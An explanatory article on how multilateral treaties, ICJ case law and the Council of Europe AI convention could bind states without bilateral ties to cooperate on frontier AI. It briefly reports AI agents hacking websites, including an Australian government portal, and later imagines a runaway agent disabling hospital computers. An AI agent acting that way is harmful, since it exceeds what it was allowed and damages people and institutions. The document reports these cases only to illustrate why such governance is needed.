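# Multilateral treaties for governing frontier AI among states without bilateral ties

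## Treaties, frontier AI and what it means to have no bilateral ties

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states that binds them under international law. States use such treaties for problems that no two of them could settle alone, such as the thinning of the ozone layer or the safety of merchant shipping. Two governments that have joined the same treaty can owe each other duties even if they have never dealt with each other directly. In 2026 several governments proposed such a treaty for the most advanced AI. It is far from clear that one would work, because the states that matter most distrust each other and the technology changes much faster than treaties usually do.

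### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems built on them. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, code and images, and a single model can then translate, write software or analyse data without separate training for each task. The systems include agents, which use a model to carry out tasks online with little supervision. A model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary next year, which makes it difficult to write a legal definition.

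People mostly reach these models over the internet, so users in one state rely on computers and companies in another. In June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign access to the most powerful models of Anthropic, an American developer, for two weeks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026), the episode alarmed Europeans about their dependence on the United States. Models can also be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, the state where the model was trained loses most of its control over what people do with it.

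AI agents can also cause harm across a border without any person crossing it. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. An Australian investigator of such a case would want records held in the United States, and could request them under treaties between the two countries, which are close allies. Many pairs of states have no such treaties, and an agent's errors seem unlikely to stay among allies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a high-level Security Council meeting in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier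 AI.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Treaties depend on consent. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, published in 1999, gives four conditions for a treaty in the broad sense: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the instrument, and the agreement is in writing. A proposed treaty must go through several steps before it creates duties, and it can stall at any of them.

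Negotiation is the first stage of making a treaty, and it has no fixed end. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under an older convention on inhumane weapons. Twelve years later they still had no binding treaty, and Mark Leon Goldberg interviewed a UN specialist about the latest setback on his podcast, Global Dispatches.

If negotiators agree on a text, they adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. At a treaty conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Inside an international organisation, one of its organs usually adopts the text by resolution. The treaty does not apply to a state that was outvoted unless that state later consents to it.

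Most large treaties are signed subject to ratification, which means that a signatory has shown willingness to proceed but has not yet agreed to be bound. From the time it signs, however, it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty can lapse. In 2002 the United States, which had signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, announced that it would not become a party and so disclaimed any obligation arising from its signature.

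Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and to pass the laws that the treaty requires. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The state then deposits a document recording its consent with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the records and informs the other parties. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, though the treaty may limit who can accede.

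The last step is entry into force, for which multilateral treaties commonly require a set number of states to consent. Some also require particular kinds of states to be among them, or add a waiting period. If a treaty does not specify, the consent of every negotiating state is presumed to be required. Once in force, the treaty applies only to the states that have consented to it. A hundred states could bring an AI convention into force without the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and the convention would place no duty on either government.

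Two parties to the same treaty may not owe each other exactly the same duties, because a state can attach a reservation when it joins. A reservation is a statement by which a state tries to exclude or alter some provisions as they apply to itself. Reservations must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and some treaties prohibit them. Negotiators who allow reservations may bring in reluctant states, but the parties' duties will be less uniform.

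### Conventions, protocols and texts that do not bind

Whether an international instrument is a binding treaty depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, which can be difficult to establish. The title is not a reliable guide. The terms "treaty", "convention" and "agreement" overlap, and according to the United Nations guide, titles normally have no overriding legal effect. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong and the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment are both called declarations, but only the first is a binding treaty.

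A multilateral convention is a treaty among three or more states, usually open for others to join. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is one example. A framework convention is a multilateral convention that sets general duties, creates institutions such as a regular meeting of the parties, and leaves the details to later instruments. The UN's climate convention works this way. This design lets states agree on a structure before they agree on numerical targets, at the risk that they never agree on the targets.

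Those details often arrive in a protocol, a later treaty that adds specific duties to the framework and binds only the states that accept it. The ozone treaties are the standard example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set out the general aims, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with substantive obligations on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Because states accept a protocol separately, a framework can have an outer ring of parties with general duties and an inner ring with stricter ones. (Diplomats also use "protocol" for several other things, including treaties that amend older treaties. Here it always means the kind that builds on a framework.)

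A bilateral agreement has two parties and may or may not be binding. It is usually quicker to conclude than a multilateral treaty. For routine matters, two governments can bind themselves by signature alone, or by exchanging notes in which the second repeats the text of the first, often without going to a legislature. But a hundred states would need 4,950 bilateral agreements to cover every pair among them, whereas a single convention could cover them all.

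AI is already the subject of many non-binding instruments, which are declarations, norms and technical standards that create expectations without legal duties. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that the ethical principles from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have the widest sign-up of any set of AI principles. Even texts without legal force can be hard to negotiate. Dwan, who also worked on the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation, recalled that some developing countries suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. Non-binding texts can also gain legal force later. Some of the content of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted as a non-binding text in 1948, has since become customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Until a declaration gains legal force in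 some such way, a state that ignores it breaks no legal obligation under it.

### Three kinds of missing tie

Two states can lack an agreement on AI, a treaty on criminal cooperation, or diplomatic relations. These gaps have different consequences and do not always occur together. The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Taiwan since 1979, but the offices representing them signed an agreement on legal assistance in criminal matters in 2002.

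#### No agreement on AI

Most pairs of states are in this position. India and Pakistan are a useful example because they have a comparable agreement on nuclear accidents. In 2007 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident involving their own nuclear weapons that could spread fallout across the border or risk a nuclear war. No public agreement between them covers AI. If an AI agent running in one country started to disable power stations in the other, general international law on harm to other states would still apply, and officials could call each other, but the two governments would have no agreed duty to warn, no agreed contact for the purpose, and no agreed definition of an AI incident.

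#### No treaty on criminal cooperation

Japan and Lebanon have embassies in each other's capitals but no bilateral treaty on extradition or on mutual legal assistance, the formal help states give each other in gathering evidence for criminal cases. This gap drew wide attention in December 2019, when Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of the carmaker Nissan, fled to Beirut while awaiting trial in Tokyo. Lebanon, of which he is a citizen, questioned him and barred him from travelling, but did not send him back. A treaty might not have changed that outcome, since many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. The lack of a treaty makes a clearer difference when Japan needs evidence. Without a treaty that covers the case, Japan can ask Lebanon for bank records or server logs, but Lebanon can decide each request as it sees fit. An inquiry into a misused AI model could easily depend on logs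 that a company deletes after a few weeks.

#### No diplomatic relations or recognition

The United States and North Korea have never had diplomatic relations, and Sweden looks after American interests in Pyongyang. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over several cyberattacks, including the WannaCry malware that had disrupted British hospitals the year before. They could publish the charges, but they had no bilateral treaty under which to request evidence from North Korea's justice ministry, and no ambassador in Pyongyang to press the matter. A warning about a dangerous AI system would face the same problem and have to go through Sweden, the two countries' missions to the UN in New York, or some improvised route.

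Recognition is separate from diplomatic relations. A government recognises a state by accepting that it is one, and diplomatic relations require both sides to agree to deal with each other through permanent channels. A government can break off relations with a state it still recognises. Without recognition, a formal bilateral treaty is even harder to conclude, because signing one would ordinarily imply that the other side is a state. A multilateral convention may then be the only kind of treaty that both sides could accept politically.

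### The position in late 2026

The only binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe convention, had 21 signatories in October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified it and it was not in force. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. After their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, however, the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a UN framework convention in September, and The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* noted that Turkey's president had similarly called for a common legal framework. More than twenty states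 and the EU signed a declaration in favour of binding international oversight of frontier models, as The Business Times of Singapore reported in Chinese. But the American president told the Shenzhen gathering that his country would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah. He had just said that the technology needed careful management, so the dispute is more about who may make rules for AI than about whether it carries risks.

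### What a convention would have to do

For pairs like the ones above, a convention would first have to create duties. India and Pakistan, for example, would each owe the other a warning about a serious AI incident. The convention would also have to give states a way to send each other requests. A duty to help is of little use if nobody knows which office to contact, or if requests must go through an embassy and there is none, so the text would need to name the responsible authorities and specify what they must answer and how soon.

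Checking compliance is harder. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* identifies a lack of trust among countries as a fundamental problem for common safeguards, and states with no other ties have little besides trust to rely on. Xinhua reported that at the September meeting in New York, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Governments would still have to build these systems.

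A treaty on frontier AI also has to be kept current. Unless a treaty has its own amendment procedure, changing it requires the consent of all the parties, with the same formalities as the original. That rigidity is useful for a border or a peace settlement, but a technical rule about frontier models could be out of date before the first few states had ratified it.

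## How a multilateral treaty binds states that have no other relations

A hundred states would need 4,950 bilateral agreements to connect every pair. Each of n states needs a treaty with n − 1 others, and each treaty covers two states, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. The 193 members of the UN would need 18,528 bilateral treaties, or 193 ratifications of a single convention. A new state could join the convention by depositing one document instead of negotiating 193 more treaties.

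The figure of 18,528 overstates the problem a little, because most pairs of states have no AI business with each other. But if only five states hosted frontier developers, and each wanted a treaty with every other state, they would need 950 treaties, still far more than diplomats could negotiate before the technology changed.

The formula also shows that a convention covers few pairs at first. Twenty ratifications link 190 pairs, about 1 per cent of the total, and even when half of the world's states have joined, only about a quarter of the pairs are covered. These figures assume that ratification connects a state to every other party, including those it refuses to deal with. The law of treaties mostly supports that assumption, though states have found several ways to avoid such connections.

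### What the law of treaties requires

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, apply and end treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials and international courts treat many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. The article has no exception for parties that lack embassies in each other's capitals or have no other dealings. Under Article 74, two states can conclude a treaty without having diplomatic relations, and doing so does not in itself change their diplomatic position. A government that worries about appearances can therefore join the same convention as an enemy without moving closer to diplomatic relations. The United States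 and North Korea, for example, are both parties to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Article 63 deals with states that fall out after they have joined. Breaking off diplomatic or consular relations leaves their duties under the treaty standing, except so far as those relations are "indispensable for the application of the treaty". The exception is narrow. A state that has broken off relations with another cannot keep an ambassador there, so that part of the law on embassies has nothing to apply to, but the host must still protect the empty building. If an AI convention named a contact office in each state, or let a secretariat pass messages on, a government could hardly argue that embassies were indispensable. (War is a separate matter. Article 73 leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out.)

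States outside a treaty can take on duties or gain rights under it only by consent, and Articles 34 to 37 of the Vienna Convention require clearer consent for duties than for rights. An outsider takes on a duty only if the parties intended to impose it and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. The parties must also intend to grant a right, but the law presumes the outsider's consent unless that state indicates otherwise. The usual example of such a right comes from the Suez Canal convention of 1888, in which a small group of powers agreed to keep the canal open to ships of every nation.

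Once an outsider has accepted a duty, changing or revoking it takes the consent of both the parties and the outsider, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties also need the outsider's consent to revoke a right they gave it, if they intended the right to be irrevocable without that consent. A treaty rule can also bind outsiders by becoming customary law, as Article 38 recognises, but custom usually needs widespread and consistent practice, so it seems poorly suited to technical rules that states may have to rewrite every year.

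### Qatar and the neighbours that cut ties

On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their airports and airspace to Qatari-registered aircraft. All five states were parties to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation. Its Article 84 allows the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, to decide disagreements about the convention that the parties cannot settle by negotiation. Qatar filed a complaint with the Council that October. The four states objected that the Council had no jurisdiction, lost the vote by 23 to 4 with 6 abstentions, and appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states.

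Qatar's neighbours had two main objections, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), and neither relied on the claim that cutting ties had ended their duties under the Chicago Convention. One was that the real dispute went well beyond aviation. The neighbours accused Qatar of breaking a set of regional agreements and described the flight bans as countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach. The Court replied that a disagreement about the convention is still a disagreement about the convention when it is part of a wider dispute. The neighbours could raise countermeasures as a defence when the Council considered the merits, but the prospect of that defence did not remove the Council's power to hear the case.

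The other objection was that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. The Court held that a state can make a genuine attempt to negotiate "outside of bilateral diplomacy", and it counted the messages that Qatar had sent to ICAO in June and July 2017. This matters to states without ties, because a government could otherwise escape every claim by refusing to talk. The Court also treated the neighbours' break in relations with Qatar as a further reason to think that more talks had no reasonable chance of success, which strengthened Qatar's case for going to the Council.

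The judges rejected the appeal unanimously and upheld the Council's jurisdiction by fifteen votes to one, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The same day, they gave a parallel judgment under a separate treaty on air transit. Saudi Arabia was not a party to that treaty, so Qatar could use it against only three of its four neighbours.

The ruling is consistent with an earlier one in a case between India and Pakistan. India had barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace in 1971 and argued that it had already suspended the aviation treaties with respect to Pakistan. In 1972 the ICJ held that a state cannot disable a treaty's dispute-settlement clause merely by declaring that it has suspended the treaty.

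But Qatar's victory was limited. Three years after the bans began, the ICJ had decided only that the ICAO Council could hear the complaint. The airspace reopened in January 2021 because the governments reached a political settlement. The aviation treaty's more immediate benefit may have been practical. Within weeks of the break, ICAO was discussing contingency routes over the high seas with all the governments involved.

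### Duties owed to all parties

Qatar complained about harm to itself. Many treaty duties are likewise owed by one particular party to another, even when a hundred states have signed the treaty. If a state fails to protect an embassy, for instance, the state that sent the diplomats is the obvious one to complain. But some treaties protect an interest that all the parties share, and a breach may injure no other state. The clearest example is a state that tortures its own citizens. No other state could complain about this if only injured states had the right to do so.

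A multilateral treaty can create duties that each party owes to all the others (in Latin, *erga omnes partes*), including states with which it has no other relations. Any party may invoke the breach of such a duty, even if it has suffered no special harm.

The ICJ applied this idea in a case about Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad who had fled to Senegal. Victims of his regime had complained to Belgian prosecutors, and Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him. In 2009 Belgium sued Senegal under the Convention against Torture, which requires a state either to submit a suspected torturer for prosecution or to extradite him. The alleged torture had taken place in Chad, so it was doubtful that Belgium itself had been injured. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022) explains that Belgium could bring the claim because each party owes the convention's duties to all the others. The Court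 ruled that Senegal had to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré (ICJ press release, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)*, 2012). A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016. Belgium and Senegal had ordinary diplomatic relations, so the case did not test the rule between states without them, but the rule does not depend on such relations.

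In November 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia lies more than 10,000 kilometres from Myanmar, and its own citizens were not among the victims. Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue, as the law firm Fietta notes in its account of the case. The judges rejected that objection by fifteen votes to one, according to the press release *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022). They held that other parties could assert their common interest even though Bangladesh, which had taken in a huge number of refugees, was more affected. Bangladesh might not have been able to sue at all, because it had attached a reservation to the clause that lets parties go to the Court.

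The same judgment, ICJ (2022), shows how little direct contact two states need before they have a legal dispute. The Court relied on four speeches to the UN General Assembly, two by each side, and on a note that The Gambia sent to Myanmar's mission in New York a month before it filed the case. The speeches did not mention the Genocide Convention, and Myanmar never answered the note. Myanmar argued that a dispute requires each side to know that the other opposes its position. The Court refused to require an explicit reply, because any government could then prevent a case by staying silent. It inferred from the circumstances, including Myanmar's silence, that Myanmar rejected the claims.

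On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled on the merits and found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) lists the remedies, which include the safe and voluntary return of refugees and compensation where return or other restitution is impossible. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. A UN commission of lawyers had endorsed such requests in 2001, but its commentary acknowledged that this went somewhat beyond existing law. The Court declined The Gambia's request to order citizenship for all Rohingya.

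The judgment also helps claimants that cannot obtain the evidence. Myanmar had refused access to investigators and controlled much of the relevant information. The Court therefore drew inferences from gaps in the evidence more freely, according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), but it did not lower the standard of proof or shift the burden to Myanmar. A state that complained about another state's AI developers would probably have a similar problem, since the logs and test results would be in the other state's territory.

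Getting a judgment against a state is easier than getting the state to comply with it. Myanmar's government called the ICJ's genocide ruling unfair the day after it was issued, as AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). Human Rights Watch notes that the UN Security Council can act to enforce ICJ judgments but has never done so.

How far these rulings would apply to an AI convention is uncertain. Torture and genocide are grave crimes against people, and the Court relied on the shared values behind the treaties that prohibit them. A rule about testing software less obviously rests on such values. A 2014 judgment on whaling gives some support for a broader reading. In that case, the ICJ ruled for Australia against Japan over whales in the Southern Ocean that belonged to neither state. But Japan had not contested Australia's right to sue, so the judges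 did not have to justify it.

Negotiators could settle which duties any party may invoke by listing them in the treaty. A duty to secure model weights against theft seems a good candidate, because a stolen model could be used against anyone. A duty to answer a particular request for records mainly concerns the state that made the request. There is a case for keeping the list short. Judge Xue Hanqin, who dissented in both the Habré and the Rohingya cases, distinguished a common interest in compliance from a right to sue over it. Governments that don't want to face claims from many other parties may well agree with her, and some might stay out of the convention for that reason.

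### Why a claimant also needs a jurisdiction clause

Even when any party may invoke a breach, no international court automatically has the power to hear the complaint. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, which they often do through a clause in the treaty itself. The Gambia relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, and Belgium on a similar clause in the Convention against Torture.

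The International Court of Justice treats whether a state is bound by an obligation separately from whether the Court can hear a case about it. In 1995 it accepted that the right of peoples to self-determination creates duties owed to everyone, but it declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because that would have required ruling on the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. In 2006 the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not use the Genocide Convention to bring Rwanda before the Court. Rwanda was still fully bound by the ban on genocide, but it had made a reservation to Article IX, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes under the convention.

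Jurisdiction over one claim does not give a court jurisdiction over others. According to the ICJ's case page for *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)*, the Court took up the claims under the Convention against Torture but found that it had no jurisdiction over Belgium's claim about crimes under customary law, because the two governments had not been in dispute about those crimes when Belgium filed its case.

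This is a serious obstacle for frontier AI. The United States and China have both made reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, and neither has a general declaration in force that accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction. An AI convention with a compulsory court clause might therefore lose the two states whose participation matters most, while an optional clause might leave other parties with no court in which to assert their rights against those states. The ICAO model is a possible compromise. As the ICJ observed in the Qatar case, the ICAO Council consists of government representatives and is not a court in the proper sense, though states can appeal its decisions to judges. Governments may find such a body less threatening, but its members are also likely to vote with their countries' allies.

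### How states shut one another out

Governments have four main tools for getting the benefits of a convention without taking on duties to a particular rival. The tools differ mostly in who can use them and when.

#### Non-application

Article XIII of the agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) allows two members to have no WTO relations with each other. Either may refuse relations when one of them joins, but an existing member must give notice before the organisation approves the newcomer's terms. A member that misses this deadline cannot use the clause later, even if relations worsen. Turkey used it against Armenia, with which it had no diplomatic relations, when Armenia joined in 2003. The United States used it against Russia in 2012 because a Cold War law prevented it from granting Russia permanent normal tariffs. Congress changed the law, and the two countries began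 to apply the agreement to each other within months.

#### Objections to new members

The Apostille Convention of 1961 replaced the slow authentication of foreign documents, such as birth certificates, with a single standard certificate. Under Article 12, existing parties have six months to object when a new state accedes. The convention then applies between the new state and every party that did not object. Serbia and Spain, which do not recognise Kosovo, were among those that objected when it joined. States can also object for non-political reasons. Germany objected to India's accession despite full diplomatic relations, because the treaty depends on whether a state trusts the other's paperwork. Similar objections could arise in an AI convention, where a government might doubt that another's laboratories could keep shared test results secret. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes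 a stricter approach and controls entry itself, requiring an invitation for most outside states.

#### Reservations

A reservation normally excludes part of a treaty, but it can also lead one party to refuse treaty relations with another. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, a state that objects to another's reservation may declare that it does not want the treaty to apply between them at all. If it objects without definitely saying this, the treaty applies between the two without the provisions that the reservation concerns. A state that stays silent for twelve months normally counts as having accepted the reservation.

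Accepted reservations also apply reciprocally, so a party that excludes its own duty to hand over incident logs cannot demand logs from parties that accepted the reservation. Most governments would be worse off without those logs, but the loss would matter less to a state with many developers of its own and little need for other parties' records.

#### Declarations of non-recognition

Several Arab states have declared, when joining conventions to which Israel is a party, that their accession does not imply recognition of Israel. Such a declaration is harmless by itself, because joining the same multilateral treaty does not amount to recognition. Some states went further, as Kuwait did when it joined the convention against racial discrimination in 1968 and added that it had no obligation to apply the convention towards Israel. Israel objected to the political character of Kuwait's statement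 and announced that it would treat Kuwait in the same way.

It is doubtful whether a state can exclude another like this unless a clause in the treaty allows it. The issue came up again after Palestine joined the same convention in 2014. Israel declared that it had no treaty relations with Palestine, and Palestine later filed a complaint against it. In 2019, the UN committee that supervises the convention decided that it could hear the complaint, partly because human rights duties are not an exchange of favours between pairs of states. But the committee is not a court, and some of its members dissented.

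#### The effect on an AI convention

Each exclusion removes treaty relations between only one pair of states, so a convention with 100 parties and 30 exclusions would still link 4,920 of 4,950 pairs. But governments would exclude their rivals, and the 30 missing pairs could easily be the ones with no other way to warn each other. A convention that allowed no exclusions, however, might never attract those governments.

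Negotiators could reduce the damage by allowing exclusions only for some duties. A state might reasonably refuse to share software or evidence with an enemy, but warning that enemy about a runaway AI agent requires little of the sender and may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Exclusion also has less effect on duties that protect everyone. If a party must make its developers test a model before release, a rival it has excluded benefits from the testing too.

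### Taiwan and the separate customs territory

Taiwan is outside most treaties, but a convention to track advanced AI chips would have a large gap without it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI processors, including those that Nvidia designs. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and the UN Secretary-General follows the Assembly's practice when deciding whose ratifications to accept. Taiwan therefore cannot join a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General in the ordinary way, even if the other parties would like it to.

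China's ratification would not make up for Taiwan's absence from the treaty. Beijing regards Taiwan as its territory, and under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention a treaty normally binds a party throughout its territory. Beijing might well claim that its ratification covered the island. But it does not govern Taiwan, so it could not inspect a TSMC factory or order the company to produce its sales records. Such a claim would also make it harder for Taipei to cooperate.

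The WTO avoids the question of statehood by admitting both states and any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade and the other matters that the agreement covers. This category came from the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, which used it for places such as Hong Kong. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", three weeks after China. It has most of the rights of any other member, including the right to bring cases. In 2016 a WTO panel upheld part of its complaint about Canadian duties on steel pipe, although Canada has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Fisheries treaties use a similar category, and Taiwan takes part in managing Pacific tuna as a "fishing entity".

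An AI convention could copy this by opening itself to any territory that has full control over its own chip exports and data centres. Getting China to agree would be harder than drafting the clause. China accepted the arrangement in the WTO because it badly wanted to join and understood that it would enter before Taiwan. It may see less to gain from an AI convention, and more to lose if Taiwan joined a security treaty than a trade one.

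If China refused, Taipei could still make commitments outside the convention. The Vienna Convention's rules were written for states, but Article 3 preserves any legal force that agreements with other participants may have. If Taipei promised in writing to report large chip shipments, it might not become a party to any treaty, but its reports would give the other governments most of the information they needed.

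### An example with three states

A hypothetical convention imposes three duties. Each party must warn any other party likely to be affected by a serious AI incident. It must answer requests for technical records through a named office within 72 hours. It must also make developers on its territory test frontier models before releasing them, a duty it owes to all parties. States A and B have joined. They have no diplomatic relations, but neither has excluded treaty relations with the other. State C, which has not joined, is home to a frontier developer that rents a data centre in B. An AI agent running in that data centre goes wrong and starts disabling hospital computers in A.

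| Who owes the duty | To whom | Duties under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | Warn A, answer its request for records, and apply the testing rule to developers in B |
| A | B | The same three duties, if the positions are reversed |
| C | A and B | None, unless C accepts a duty in writing |
| A and B | C | None, unless the parties meant to give outsiders a right |

B cannot refuse to help on the ground that A has no embassy there. A's office writes directly to B's, and the 72 hours begin. B can order the data centre's operator to produce the logs even though the developer is foreign, because the data centre is on B's territory. B cannot supply anything that exists only in C, such as the developer's training records or the engineers who understand the fault.

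For those, A has to ask C, and C may decline. General international law still forbids C to knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm others. But A would have to show what C knew and what it should have done, and that law has no 72-hour deadline. The developer owes A nothing under the convention, because treaties of this kind place duties on governments, which then have to impose rules on companies.

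C could take on a single duty without joining the convention. If the parties had provided for it, C might write to the depositary and promise to warn them of incidents involving its developer. C would then be bound by that promise, and could not withdraw it unilaterally unless the parties had agreed to allow that. If the convention gave every state a right to receive warnings, C could also claim them from A and B without giving any in return. The parties may think this worth allowing, since an incident that C isn't warned about could spread from there.

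Now suppose B had never applied the testing rule to anyone. A distant party, D, whose hospitals are unharmed, could demand that B comply, because B owes that duty to all parties. D could take B to the ICJ only if the convention had a jurisdiction clause and neither had opted out of it. Neither A nor D could use the convention to sue C. If C joined a year later, its duties would normally start on the day the convention entered into force for it, so A would still have no claim under the convention over C's part in the attack on A's hospitals.

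## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The only existing treaty on AI is much less demanding than the hypothetical convention with its 72-hour deadline. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights and is separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers, on which every member state has a seat, adopted the text in May 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius that September. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Argentina. China, India and Russia did not take part.

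The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report with the treaty. The report is useful for working out what the drafters meant by some very general phrases, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

### What the parties must do

The Council of Europe convention addresses harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. This includes both a program that ranks job applications and a frontier model. The convention has no separate category for the most capable models. Instead, each party's measures must be proportionate to the severity and likelihood of the harm.

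Each party must keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations and try to protect its democratic institutions from misuse of the technology. Other articles cover transparency, accountability, discrimination, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions.

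Article 16 is the closest thing in the convention to a safety rule. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life. Where appropriate, those measures must require testing before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

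Most of these duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can keep its existing laws if it thinks they are good enough. According to the explanatory report, the measures may include non-binding guidance, and the convention creates no new human rights. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the convention for the Global Public Policy Institute think tank, Hoxtell (2025) expects this freedom to produce inconsistent results. To reduce the variation, the Council of Europe has developed a voluntary risk assessment method called HUDERIA, which any state can use, even if it has not signed the convention.

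### The choice on private companies

Under Article 3, parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a welfare agency hires a developer to run a chatbot for claimants, the rules cover the chatbot. For all other private activity, a party must "address" the risks and declare how it will do so. It can apply the convention's main rules to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary, so a government might well cite a safety pledge that its developers had signed. A party can change its declaration at any time, and nothing in the text prevents it from moving to the weaker option.

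According to Hoxtell, how the rules should apply to companies was one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations. The European Commission wanted the rules to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because the Biden administration could not promise more than existing American law allowed. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, which prevailed, but the Commission secured the requirement that each party declare its choice. Hoxtell's account relies on only seven interviews with unnamed people, but they include participants from different sides, and the final text is consistent with their accounts.

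Hoxtell slightly overstates the case in sometimes describing private companies as excluded from the treaty, since a party that ignored private risks altogether would be in breach. But the treaty does treat private companies differently from public authorities, and CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted this.

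The convention's treaty record lists declarations from only three signatories as of October 2026. The EU will use its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across its member states, to apply the convention's main rules to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Norway will also apply the rules to private companies, but its one-sentence declaration names no law. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead, but did not specify them.

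Norway's declaration is formally the broadest, because it has no limit tied to a particular market. The EU's is the most informative, since other parties can read the AI Act and see what companies must do. The Act would cover an American developer with European customers, but apparently not a model trained in Europe but sold only elsewhere. The EU can amend the Act without consulting the other parties, although it would still have to apply the convention's rules in some form. Another party could hardly tell from Ukraine's declaration whether Ukraine was complying. Ukraine has excluded the territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.

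The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed without making a declaration. They would have to make one when they ratified.

### Security, defence and research

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. A company that used AI to analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence service could therefore be exempt, even though it was acting for a public authority. Exempt activities must still comply with international law. The convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, as well as police work that does not involve national security. The drafters excluded national defence entirely, following the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit.

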